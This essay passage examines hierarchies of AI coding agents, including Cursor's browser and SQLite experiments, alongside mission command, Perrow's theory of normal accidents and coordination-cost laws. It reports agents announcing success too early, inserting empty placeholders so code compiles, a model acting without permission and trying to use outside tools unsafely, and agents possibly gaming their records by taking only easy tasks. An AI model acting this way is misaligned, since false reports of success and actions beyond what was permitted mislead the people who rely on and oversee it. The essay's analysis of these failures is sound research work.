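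Copies of a language model should lose less information than Bartlett's volunteers did, because an instance can pass on a text word for word and every worker can look up the original instructions. This strengthens Marris and Mueller's old objection to Williamson, that monitoring could keep errors from building up and so let a firm grow without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this objection because a copy can't be more faithful than its original. That is true when each person sees only the previous copy, but a worker who can consult the original instructions can repair a bad copy.

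Even with perfect copying, some information would be lost, because a planner can't pass on what nobody wrote down and must omit some of the rest. Sending every worker all the information would use up the context that the hierarchy was meant to save. A planner that leaves the method to the worker, as armies do, has less to pass on. Copies of one model probably interpret an instruction the same way, which prevents some misunderstandings, but they may all misread an ambiguous one.

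Williamson's account therefore favors few levels, with many workers under each planner. Cursor, a company that makes coding agents, has built hierarchies roughly like this. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) describes a demonstration in which one of Cursor's machines had nine planners and 111 active worker tasks, or about twelve per planner. If each planner had twelve subordinates, three handovers would connect one planner to 1,728 workers. If each handover preserved 90% of the first planner's intentions, 73% would reach the workers.

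### Who solves the hard problems?

*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) models organizations in which workers learn to solve common problems and refer the rest to specialists. Only a few people then need to acquire rare knowledge, and they don't spend time on routine work. *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies* (Garicano and Hubbard) estimates that hierarchy raises the output of American lawyers by at least 30%.

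Copies of one model have no such reason to form a hierarchy. They have the same training, so a worker gains nothing by referring a problem to another copy, unless that copy has more relevant information in its context. The reason does apply when models differ in ability and price. A cheap model can do the routine work and an expensive one the rest, and because messages cost little, the cheap model can refer problems to the expensive one often.

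Referring problems upward can greatly improve reliability if the worker can identify which ones to refer. Suppose 5% of steps are hard, and a cheap model gets a fifth of those wrong but makes no other mistakes. Its overall error rate is 1%, which gives it almost no chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. If it refers every hard step to a stronger model that gets 1% of them wrong, the chance rises to 61%. If it recognizes and refers only half of the hard steps, the chance is 0.5%. Cognition's cheaper model had trouble recognizing when to refer a problem.

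Cursor reverses the order by having an expensive model do the difficult thinking first and write detailed instructions for cheaper ones. The workers no longer have to recognize when a task is beyond them, but the planner has to anticipate where the difficulties will be.

### From equal agents to a tree

Cursor arrived at this design after several failures. Wilson Lin, the engineer who led the experiments, first asked a single agent to build a web browser. The agent lost track of its work and repeatedly announced success far too early.

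Lin then tried groups of agents with equal status, as he reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. The agents coordinated through a shared file that listed who was doing what. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents could not claim the same task. Some agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and others changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

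Lin replaced the locks with a rule that rejected an edit if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This removed the waiting, but the agents avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for making a whole feature work. Equal status may be less of a problem when the work already comes in small pieces, as it did at first for the instances that wrote Anthropic's C compiler.

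Separating the roles worked better. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a version in which a planner wrote a plan, an executor assigned its parts to workers, and a judge decided whether another round was needed. Each round took as long as its slowest worker, and a plan fixed in advance could not adapt to new problems. Lin then gave one executor all the planning and supervision. It had too much to do, and it began to pause at random, do the workers' tasks itself, and declare the project finished too early.

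The final design is a tree. A root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can do the same. Each worker does one task on its own copy of the code, without talking to other workers, and then reports to the planner that requested the task. The report covers the finished work, any concerns, and any departures from the plan.

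Lin's first account includes a judge that decides after each cycle whether to continue. In his later account, he says he removed the judge during development, and he doesn't mention it in the final design. In both accounts, he says he removed the integrator, an agent that checked and combined everyone's changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. The workers then combined their own changes.

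The system ran for about a week, with about 2,000 agents working at once at the peak, and produced more than a million lines of code. Lin achieved this speed partly by accepting errors. When he required every change to be correct, a single typo could stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once. Once he allowed small errors, other agents soon fixed them, and he says the error rate stayed low and steady. He suggests that a final round of repairs before release could fix the rest. Typos are easy to fix at that stage, but a mistake that other code depends on is harder to remove.

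### How good was the browser?

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. In February 2026 it made agents based on the research available to paying customers, according to its *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026). Outside examinations of the browser, FastRender, are therefore useful.

When Cursor announced the project, the browser's public code was failing its automatic checks and had no build instructions. Cursor soon fixed both problems. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026), which has the same title as Lin's post, reports that the browser then worked on Willison's computer. Pages were readable and looked mostly correct, with some obvious faults, such as a huge plus sign near Google's search button. JavaScript, which many websites need, did not work because an agent had switched it off while other agents were still writing that part.

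Software Improvement Group, which sells assessments of code quality, gave the browser 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability in *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), among the worst 5% of the systems the company sees. It estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. It gave the architecture 2.1 out of 5 because the components depended heavily on one another, so a change to one was likely to affect others. The company did not test how well the browser displayed pages. Cursor presented FastRender as an experiment, and one of its engineers said in Goldman's *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026) that he would not replace Chrome with it.

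It is also unclear whether the project needed so many agents. A developer built a simpler browser in three days with a single agent. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, was impressed by the result, which had about 20,000 lines of code and used no outside Rust packages. The comparison is not controlled, because the developer guided his agent throughout, while nobody could steer Cursor's agents during a run. But the small browser shows that a million lines of code are poor evidence of how much a group has achieved.

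### Rebuilding SQLite

Cursor's next large test had a clearer measure of success. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) describes how a new version of the system rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database program, in Rust. The agents had the 835-page manual but no access to the internet or to SQLite's code and tests. Cursor graded the results with millions of database queries whose correct answers are known, and did not tell the agents about these queries.

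Cursor ran the old and new versions with four combinations of models. After four hours, the new version answered between 73% and 85% of the queries correctly and the old one between 11% and 77%. All four new runs eventually reached 100%. The table lists their costs. Two of the figures come from The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

| Planners | Workers | Cost of the new run |
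|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own inexpensive model. Workers used most of the tokens in every run, so their price had the largest effect on the total cost. The workers cost $411 in the cheapest run and $9,373 in the most expensive one. A better planner did not always save money. With Fable 5 as the planner, planning took far fewer tokens than with Opus 4.8, but the workers used several times as many.

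Both versions had planners and workers, so the experiment mainly shows how much the rules of a hierarchy matter. With Grok 4.5, the old version made 68,000 sets of changes in two hours, about 70 times as many as the new one, but most of this work was probably wasted. Changes by different agents clashed more than 70,000 times, compared with fewer than 1,000 in the new run. The old version also produced three packages for handling SQL, the database's query language, because planners unaware of one another had solved the same problem.

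In the new version, planners must make the design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches of the tree decide the same question. They record their decisions in shared documents. Code that depends on a decision links to it, and the compiler checks the link. When two changes conflict, a neutral agent combines them. This agent does part of the integrator's old job, but only for conflicting changes, so the rest don't have to wait. With the Fable 5 combination, both versions eventually answered every query, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908.

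Four successes in four runs are better evidence of reliability than the single successes of the compiler and the Bun port. If each run had only a 50% chance of success, all four would succeed about 6% of the time. But Cursor had also wanted to test GPT-5.6 Sol, and dropped it because the model fell into runaway loops and there was no time to adjust the prompts. The record is less impressive if that counts as a failure. Cursor also chose a task on which it knew the old version did poorly, and the models had very probably seen SQLite's public code during training.

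The conclusion also depends heavily on the collection of queries, which tests whether a database gives the right answers but not whether the data survive a power failure. Cursor looked for cheating after each run, but Lin says the company has not closely analyzed the one codebase it published. If a task did not have millions of known answers, the reviewers would have to check much more of the work themselves.

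### When the planner is wrong

A mistake by the root planner can affect every part of a project, while a worker's mistake may affect only the worker's own part. Suppose the root planner makes 20 design decisions that all have to be right, and it gets each one right 99% of the time. It will get all 20 right 82% of the time. Even with perfect workers, the project's chance of success can't exceed 82% unless something other than the planner corrects its errors. If something does catch and reverse nine in ten of those errors in time, the limit rises to 98%.

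Workers could catch a planner's bad decision, since it reaches many of them. If ten workers encounter it and each independently has a 20% chance of noticing, at least one notices 89% of the time. But workers that are copies of the planner may all find its reasoning convincing, and weaker models may not understand the decision well enough to object. Cursor's workers know little about the wider project. Agents also tend to follow even bad instructions, as Lin found with the browser.

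A warning has to travel up the tree to reach the root. If each level passes on 90% of warnings, 73% get through three levels, and the root still has to pick out the important ones from many reports. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn call an organization uncontrollable when its head has too little information to diagnose what is wrong. They argue from a simulation that every hierarchy eventually reaches this state, even in a stable environment. The claim seems too strong for software, where a planner can inspect the code instead of relying on reports, although it can't read a million lines at once.

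Compilers and tests catch some of the top-level planners' errors, especially contradictory decisions, but they may miss a consistent design that is wrong for the purpose. Cursor's first browser could display pages without JavaScript support, but its architecture was unsuitable for a full browser. Lin blamed his own initial instructions. He had also assumed that the agents would know how fast the browser should be and which parts to write themselves, and had to specify both in later runs. Lin made the most important corrections himself, by watching the results and starting again.

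Reviewers could examine a plan before the workers begin. Cursor gives its reviewers different information, such as a worker's full record, only its output, or only the code, and has tried different models. Lin believes these reviews contributed a lot to the quality of the SQLite runs, but he gives no detection rates. Planning could also be done three times, though a reviewer would then have to choose between the three plans. In the cheapest run, all the planning cost about $930, so doing it three times would have brought the total to about $3,200, less than a third of the cost of the GPT-5.5 run.

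Someone also needs the authority to act on an objection. Cursor found that agents avoided changing central code even when it was clearly necessary, so the new version lets any agent make a small change outside its own area and leave a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old design then fails to compile, and the agents responsible for that code read the comment and adapt their work. A worker with this permission can correct a planner's mistake without waiting for a warning to reach the top, but it can also overturn a good decision because it never saw the reasons behind that decision.

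## Delegated authority and mission command

Armies let subordinates depart from a plan but try to make sure the subordinates know the reasons behind it. Under mission command, the superior sets only the purpose and limits of a task, so a subordinate whose method stops working can try another that serves the same purpose. In an AI organization, this would let a worker correct a planner's mistake without working against the planner's aim.

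### What a mission order contains

The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), a manual on command, defines mission command as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation." Delegation must fit the situation, so the superior still decides how much freedom each task allows. The superior also remains responsible for the result.

A mission order starts with the purpose, which the Army calls the commander's intent. It explains why the operation matters and what the situation should be when it ends. Under the manual, commanders should keep it to a brief paragraph so that soldiers two levels down can remember it. The order also gives the task, the resources and the limits, such as a deadline or a boundary the unit must not cross, but it does not specify the method.

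In April 1864, during the American Civil War, General Ulysses Grant told General William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's army, push as far as he could into enemy territory and damage the resources there. He left Sherman "free to execute" this in his own way but asked to see his plan as early as possible. Sherman replied that he would also keep Johnston too busy to send troops against the other Union armies. The reply showed Grant that Sherman understood how his campaign served the wider plan.

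A detailed order would have prescribed Sherman's route and battles, so if an instruction was bad, he would have had to follow it or disobey. Decentralization alone would have let him do whatever he thought best, with no common purpose. Cursor's agents of equal status had roughly that freedom, and they made small, safe changes while none of them took on the hard problems.

### Why Moltke kept his orders short

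Mission command grew out of reforms in the Prussian army after Napoleon defeated it at Jena in 1806. The reformers realized that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and could react sooner. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, spread the idea through the army. The Germans called it *Auftragstaktik*, literally "mission tactics," and wrote it into their regulations in 1888.

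Moltke argued that every major encounter with the enemy creates a new situation, so detailed plans for what comes afterwards are mostly wasted. *How the Germans Defined Auftragstaktik* (Vandergriff, 2018) quotes his 1869 instructions, in which he told commanders to order no more than necessary and not to plan beyond what they could foresee. The highest orders should be the shortest and most general, and each level below should add the detail it needs. The people closest to events settle the details last, when they know most.

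An order written this way can still apply after the plan changes. *Commander's Intent* recommends wording orders so that they remain valid in spirit as a fight develops, and gives the example of an advance guard that meets the enemy. The guard's job is to gain time and space for the main force to deploy, and that remains its job even if the hill it was supposed to hold turns out to be the wrong one.

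Moltke also thought that a commander who keeps intervening takes on other people's work and ends up with more than he can do. Cursor's executor had this problem when it did all the planning and supervision itself. For AI instances, overload may be a better reason to delegate than slow communication. A message that took a Prussian rider an hour to deliver takes an instance seconds, but a planner can still read only a limited amount at once.

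*The Auftragstaktik Problem* describes a dispute among German officers over how much authority to delegate. Supporters of detailed orders warned that enemy fire already scattered the troops, and that independent junior officers would make this worse. General von Schlichting argued that the army had to teach small units to act on their own, because modern weapons had thinned the firing lines so much that company officers could no longer control their soldiers closely.

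### Changing the method to save the purpose

The U.S. Army expects subordinates to follow their orders until they realize that the orders no longer fit the situation. They then have a duty, not just a right, to adapt. Before departing from an order, a subordinate should consider whether the change serves the superior's intent, and whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination with other units. If there is time, the subordinate reports the problem and proposes a solution. Otherwise the subordinate acts first and reports later. A useful middle course is for subordinates to announce what they intend to do and go ahead unless the commander objects.

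Suppose a plan rests on 30 assumptions, each with a 95% chance of being correct. If a single wrong assumption ruins the plan, it succeeds 21% of the time. If subordinates notice and work around four out of five wrong assumptions, the same plan succeeds 74% of the time.

The Army's example is the Allied landing in Sicily in July 1943. Strong winds blew 3,400 American paratroopers far from the drop zones where they were supposed to form a buffer ahead of the beach landings. Small groups attacked whatever enemy forces were nearby, cut communication lines and set up roadblocks. Some German reports put the number of paratroopers at ten times the real figure. The plan had failed within minutes, but the paratroopers knew its purpose and still achieved much of it. This example shows how mission command can work but not how often it does, because manuals usually contain examples that turned out well.

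Mission command also takes years of preparation. Officers need a shared doctrine and vocabulary so that a short order means the same thing to everyone. They need to practice making decisions under superiors who tolerate honest mistakes while the stakes are low. Commanders and subordinates must trust each other, because a commander will not delegate to someone whose judgment seems poor, and a subordinate will not take risks for a commander who might punish a reasonable failure. Subordinates should also know the intent two levels above them, so that if their immediate superior's task stops making sense, they can still see what it was meant to achieve.

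Even an army that teaches mission command may not practice it. General Townsend, who headed the U.S. Army's training command, admits in the Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* that many soldiers find the idea "confusing or insincere."

### Who understands the situation best?

In *The Trouble with Mission Command*, Hill and Niemi (2017) object to treating delegation as the default. They distinguish situational awareness, which is knowing what is happening, from situational understanding, which is knowing why it is happening and what to do about it. Sensors and communications have made awareness much easier to share, but understanding remains rare. The person who has it may be a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far away. Hill and Niemi think the decision should go to whoever can make the best choice in time.

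In their account, authority should move up when a mistake could have political consequences, when a problem is novel and difficult, or when few operations are under way. It should move down when decisions are urgent, when communication is poor, or when much of the relevant information never reaches headquarters. Apollo 13 is their example of a novel problem. The astronauts needed an air filter for the lunar module and could not devise one on their own, so they asked engineers at mission control for help.

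Hill and Niemi also doubt that a shared purpose is enough to coordinate people. Starlings can fly in formation without a leader because they follow simple rules and have similar abilities. The rules for decisions in war are not simple, and officers vary greatly in judgment, so they will act differently on the same intent. This can be useful when an army needs to try several solutions, but it is harmful when units have to act together.

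In *Beyond Auftragstaktik*, Lythgoe (2020) supports mission command but argues against maximum decentralization, because shared understanding goes out of date in battle just as written plans do. When a commander explains the purpose of an operation, everyone pictures how events will probably unfold. When events turn out differently, the officers' pictures of the situation drift apart, and they can stop acting in concert even if each remains loyal to the original intent.

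His account of the German crossing of the Meuse at Sedan in May 1940 shows how a subordinate's initiative can upset a commander's plan. General Heinz Guderian's corps of three armored divisions had planned and rehearsed the crossing in detail. The middle division broke through, but French troops held up the divisions on either side. That night the middle division's commander, Friedrich Kirchner, pushed on without orders.

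Guderian wanted his armored units to keep going once they had broken through, so the advance was within his intent. But it left Kirchner's division in a narrow strip of ground with little more than an infantry brigade and no tanks, while the French prepared to counterattack with tanks. Guderian raced back to the river and had a tank regiment brought across, which reached an important ridge just ahead of the French. Kirchner's initiative may have been worth the danger, but it succeeded only because Guderian had a wider view, saw the problem, and could move the reserves.

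Lythgoe's other example is Israel's campaign in the Suez Crisis of 1956, in which brigades fought almost independently with little more than mission orders. They failed to support one another and often fired on their own side. Israel then gave senior commanders more control over coordination and did far better in the Six-Day War of 1967. The two wars differed in many other ways, so the change in command can't explain all of the improvement. Even in 1967 the amount of control varied, with one division improvising its way along the coast and another carrying out a tightly controlled attack on a fortified position.

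Lythgoe's remedy is a repeating cycle in which the commander coordinates the units, tells them the intent, lets them act on it, and uses their reports to coordinate them again. The commander can keep tight control during a river crossing and loosen it during the pursuit that follows. The Army's manual also recommends adjusting control to the operation, but Lythgoe thinks Army commanders keep too much control in practice.

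### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow described a harder version of this problem in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In what he called a complex system, failures combine in ways that nobody predicted and that operators cannot see directly, so the people on the spot need the freedom to investigate and improvise. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly leads to the next, with little slack to absorb it. Operators then need centralized, rehearsed responses, because there is no time to discuss what to do and improvising could make things worse.

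A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its departments can safely make most of their own decisions. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so central control suits it. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that no organization can be both centralized and decentralized enough to run one safely. He therefore called serious accidents "normal," meaning that the system's design makes them inevitable in the long run.

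How tightly coupled an AI organization is depends partly on its designers. Cursor's early system was so tightly coupled that a single typo could stop it. Giving each worker its own copy of the code loosened the coupling, because a bad change did no harm until the worker combined it with the rest. A private copy doesn't offer this protection for payments or emails to customers, which take effect at once.

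Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found organizations that seemed to escape Perrow's dilemma. Their paper *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes flight operations on American aircraft carriers. Crews launch and land aircraft in quick succession on a crowded deck, close to fuel and explosives, and many of the sailors are very young. Rank determines who is in charge during routine work. When the pace picks up, authority over a decision passes to whoever has the relevant knowledge, even if they are junior. Any sailor on the deck who sees a danger can and must stop flight operations without asking a superior.

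A junior sailor on an aircraft carrier can stop a landing but cannot redesign the flight schedule. An aircraft that cannot land can usually circle and try again. Where stopping is safe, the power to stop is much easier to delegate than the power to try something new. An AI organization could copy this arrangement by letting any instance halt a release or a payment, while requiring approval to start one.

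The carrier studies don't settle the argument with Perrow. The Berkeley group chose organizations that already had good records, so the studies cannot show how many others follow the same practices and still have accidents. A carrier can also suspend flying, whereas a nuclear reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan examined near-accidents involving American nuclear weapons, which also had an excellent public record, and found that Perrow's theory explained them better than the optimistic one. The carriers do show that central rules and local discretion can coexist if the crew knows in advance who makes which decisions.

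### Do copies of a model make good subordinates?

Copies of one model start with the common background that an army takes years to give its officers, so the objection that officers vary in judgment applies less to them. An organization that mixes models to reduce shared mistakes gives up some of this advantage.

A planner can also easily tell workers the higher intent. A 150-word statement of purpose takes up about 200 tokens, so the planner can attach the original request and every intermediate purpose to each worker's task. This avoids much of the control loss between levels. A program could also easily keep workers up to date by making each one reread the latest version before any important step, which would repeat Lythgoe's cycle far more often than an army could.

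An instance can have the text of an instruction without acting on its purpose. The instances that put empty placeholders into Bun's code were following Sumner's instruction to make it compile, but a program full of empty functions was useless to him. A soldier who blocked a road by demolishing a bridge his own army needed would make the same kind of mistake. A clear statement of purpose might have prevented the placeholders.

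Judging when to depart from an order, and when to ask, may be the hardest condition for current models to meet. In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management research for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically. They argue that current AI systems generally comply with any request that doesn't violate a fixed rule, so if one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, a slight misunderstanding can pass down the chain unquestioned. Agents may also be less likely to challenge a request because their training rewards agreement and obedience.

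Tomašev and his coauthors want agents to recognize when a request is permissible but ambiguous, and to stop and question it. But people who receive constant requests for confirmation start approving them without looking, and a planner with hundreds of workers could fill its context with their questions.

Agents can also take too much initiative. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, describes a tradeoff between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. Armies face the same tradeoff,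 since an officer who never exceeds his orders may also give up when those orders stop working.

Trust is also difficult because soldiers build it by working together, and a new instance has no memory of earlier operations. Developers can instead keep a record of how agents perform. Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated authority, under which agents with a poor record or none face spending limits and mandatory oversight, while those with a good record work with little intervention. One record could cover every copy of a model, so evidence would accumulate much faster than for a single officer. If copies depart from their orders 1,000 times without doing harm, the true rate of harm from such departures is probably below 0.3%.

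That estimate holds only for similar tasks and the same model. A new version would need a new track record, and a thousand sensible decisions about file formats would be little help in predicting how the model handles a legal dispute. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that agents could improve their records by accepting only easy tasks.

### Setting the limits

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish atomic execution, in which an agent follows strict specifications for a narrow task, from open-ended delegation, in which it can set its own subgoals and pass parts of the work to others. How much freedom an agent should have depends on how much harm a failure would do, whether someone can check the result, and whether anyone can undo it. The system can give the task to another agent after a reversible failure, but it should stop or ask a person if the failure is serious and irreversible.

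Software can enforce limits that an officer can only write down. An agent that delegates part of its task should pass on only the permissions needed for that part, so authority shrinks at each level. A worker agent that can read a customer database but not change it can't damage the data, even if it misunderstands its orders.

Another of their rules fits less well with mission command. They recommend delegating a task only if its outcome can be verified precisely, and otherwise splitting it until each part can be. This makes errors easier to catch, but an agent with a tiny, exactly specified task has little room to adapt it. The parts may also all pass their checks without the whole achieving its purpose, especially if the planner split the task badly, so someone still has to judge the combined result against that purpose.

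Their framework is a proposal, and no experiments show how much reliability it would add. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that carry out economic transactions, turns parts of it into eight fixed policy checks and a queue for human review. Fixed checks work well for enforcing a spending limit but less well for deciding whether a payment within the limit is a sensible use of the money. Under mission command, subordinates are expected to make that kind of judgment.

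### When the assigned method defeats the purpose

Suppose an online shop's server is running out of disk space before a busy weekend. A planner tells a worker to delete all log files more than 30 days old, so that the shop can keep taking orders without losing customer data. The worker opens the files and finds that the payment program uses them to record refunds the shop still owes.

Under detailed orders, the worker deletes the files and the shop loses its record of the refunds. Under mission command, the worker moves the files to a spare disk, which frees the space and saves the records, and then reports the change. If the worker has to refer the problem upwards, it asks the planner, which may know of a better solution, but the disk could fill up while the worker waits. Under mission command, however, an overeager worker might copy the files to an outside storage service and expose the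 customers' data, unless the order rules this out.

The best rule also depends on how often each kind of mistake happens. Suppose a project has 1,000 tasks, and the method assigned for 20 of them would defeat the purpose. Workers notice 90% of these bad methods, but they also wrongly object to 1% of the 980 sound ones. A worker acting alone finds a good substitute for a bad method 90% of the time, but when it replaces a sound method, it does harm half the time. If workers ask instead, the planner answers correctly 95% of the time, and half of its mistaken changes to sound methods do harm.

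| Rule for workers | Failures where the method was bad | Failures where the method was sound | Total failures | Questions for the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow detailed orders | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Mission command | 3.8 | 4.9 | 8.7 | 0 |
| Refer upwards | 2.9 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 28 |

With these numbers, mission command prevents more than half of the failures, but most of the remaining failures come from workers changing sound methods. If workers wrongly objected to more than about 3.3% of sound methods, the project would do better with detailed orders. This threshold is low because sound methods are so common that even a small rate of wrong objections can cause more failures than correct objections prevent.

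Asking works best here because the planner is usually right and questions add little overhead. It would no longer beat mission command if the planner answered correctly less than about 71% of the time, which could happen if the planner cannot see what the worker sees. Nineteenth-century generals were often in this position. A planner that can open the same files as the worker should do better, if it has time to read them.

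None of these rules makes the whole project reliable. If all 1,000 tasks must succeed, referral gives about a 3% chance of success and mission command about 0.01%, even if no other kind of error occurs. Reviewers and tests would still have to catch the bad methods that workers miss and the bad substitutes that workers choose.

A mixed rule would keep much of the speed of mission command with less risk. Workers could make easily reversible changes on their own and report each one, but would have to ask before doing anything irreversible. If four out of five proposed changes were reversible, the planner would answer about six questions instead of 28. The worker with the log files could move them to the spare disk straight away, but would need permission to delete any.

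## Coordination costs in human teams and early multi-agent systems

When a worker refers a decision to its planner, the worker may have to wait, and the planner has to read and answer the question. All shared work has overhead like this. Members of a group wait for one another, or for something that only one of them can use at a time, and they spend effort on communication. Two of them may unknowingly do the same job. Their work can also become inconsistent when they make conflicting decisions or rely on outdated information.

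Waiting, communication and duplicated work mostly use up time and tokens, so a larger budget can often make up for them. Inconsistency is a greater threat to reliability, because it can make the finished work wrong. Reducing one of these problems may worsen another. A group that communicates less uses fewer tokens, but its members are more likely to contradict each other.

### How the costs grow with the group

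In his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote that adding manpower to a late software project makes it later. His two main reasons were that new people need training from those who already know the project and that a larger team has more communication to do. If each of n people has to coordinate with all the others, the team has n(n − 1)/2 links, which is 45 for ten people and 3,160 for eighty.

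If every pair of people on a team spent half an hour a week coordinating, each member of a ten-person team would spend 4.5 hours of a 40-hour week on coordination. In a team of eighty, each would spend 39.5 hours, leaving the whole team 40 hours for the work itself, as much as one person working alone. Output would be highest with about 40 people.

Links between team members can produce errors as well as delays. If each pair of members has a 0.1% chance of making conflicting decisions, a team of ten has a 96% chance of avoiding any conflict, while a team of eighty has only a 4% chance.

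These examples assume that every pair has to coordinate and that every link takes the same amount of time. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) point out in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* that the formula counts possible links, not the messages members actually send. If one coordinator dealt with the other 79 members, there would be only 79 links, but at half an hour each they would fill the coordinator's week. Brooks recommended what he called surgical teams, in which a few specialists make most of the changes to the code and everyone else helps them work productively (Gut and Goldman, 2024, *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*).

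Computer designers have a similar problem when they add processors to a machine. Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the part of a job that cannot be split limits the gain. If this part takes up a fraction σ of the time that one processor would need, N processors finish the job faster by a factor of

N/(1 + σ(N − 1)).

With σ at 5%, the job can never run more than 20 times as fast. Amdahl's law assumes that the job has a fixed size and that the rest divides perfectly, with no cost for coordination. John Gustafson later pointed out that people with more processors often take on bigger jobs. If the divisible part grows a hundredfold, 100 processors do the larger job about 95 times as fast as one. Gustafson's version describes throughput well, but it is little help to someone who needs to finish one particular task.

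Neil Gunther added a cost for keeping all the members consistent. His formula for the group's output, compared with that of a single member, is

N/(1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1)).

*Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) describes σ as the time lost queuing for shared resources and κ as the overhead of coordinating many units, which grows roughly with the square of their number. In the examples from *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008), both are zero for searching a text in parallel, σ is positive for tasks that need a lock, and κ is positive when several machines have to keep their own copies of the same data up to date.

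The table gives the group's output as a multiple of one member's, with σ at 0.05.

| Members | Amdahl (κ = 0) | Gunther, κ = 0.0001 | Gunther, κ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 3.5 |
| 80 | 16.2 | 14.3 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 6.6 | 0.1 |

Extra members always add a little output under Amdahl's law, but under Gunther's law output peaks and then falls. With κ at 0.01, output peaks at about ten members, and a group of 95 produces no more than one member alone. Making κ a hundred times smaller moves the peak only to about 97 members, because the best size grows with the square root of 1/κ.

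Gunther's law assumes identical members and constant σ and κ as the group grows. Computer hardware may come close to this, but an organization can change both values by rearranging its work. Cursor's twenty agents, which got about as much done as two or three, would fit Amdahl's formula if 30% to 47% of their work had to go through the shared lock one agent at a time. According to *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (2008), Amdahl's law describes the worst case, in which all the processors make their requests at the same moment, and staggering the requests gives better results.

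### Process losses in human groups

The French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann measured such losses by having people pull on a rope alone and in groups. He reported in 1913 that the average pull per person fell as the group grew.

The psychologist Ivan Steiner later described a group's output as what its members could achieve at their best, minus process losses. Some of these are losses of motivation, as when people pull less hard on a rope because others are pulling too. Others are losses of coordination, as when people pull at slightly different moments. More communication might improve the timing but would not necessarily make anyone pull harder.

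Steiner also classified tasks by how members' contributions combine. In a rope pull, contributions add up, so a weak member still helps. In a conjunctive task, the group succeeds only if every member does, as with climbers roped together. A long task that several AI instances share without checks is conjunctive, because one wrong part ruins it. Results from rope pulling may therefore overstate how well large groups suit such work.

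### Does Brooks's law hold for software?

Two research groups at ETH Zürich studied the public records of open-source projects and reached opposite conclusions. Didier Sornette's group found that output grew faster than team size in 104 of 164 projects. Ingo Scholtes's group studied 58 projects and found in its main analysis that output grew more slowly than team size in all of them.

*Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), by Thomas Maillart and Sornette, makes the case for larger teams. It argues that one person's contribution can prompt others to contribute, which produces bursts of activity. It also suggests that Sornette's group and Scholtes's group disagreed because they had studied different projects. Most of Sornette's had fewer than 50 contributors, while Scholtes had deliberately chosen projects with more than 50. On this account, extra people raise everyone's productivity in a small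 project, but the effect disappears somewhere between 30 and 50 developers.

Gut and Goldman tested this explanation by applying each group's method to the other group's projects. The choice of projects explained only part of the disagreement, and differences in measurement seemed to matter more. Sornette's group had apparently kept only periods in which the relationship between team size and output was statistically significant. Periods with a weak relationship rarely pass such a test, so the average across the remaining periods overstates the relationship. Scholtes's method had the opposite problem, because its results depended heavily on the first few days of a project.

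In a larger study, *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), including Scholtes, chose projects more carefully. They selected 201 projects with teams of 2 to more than 1,000 people, so that neither small nor large teams would dominate. They measured productivity in eight ways, including the number of changes and the complexity of the code. After they accounted for how members worked together, doubling a team's size was associated with a 22% to 30% drop in productivity per member.

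Despite that drop, the larger team as a whole produces more. Doubling a team's size multiplies its output by 1.4 to 1.56, while two separate teams of the original size would produce twice as much as one. If the same relationship holds from ten people to eighty, the larger team produces about three to four times as much with eight times as many people. This loss is large, but much milder than the collapse in the examples based on Brooks's links and Gunther's formula.

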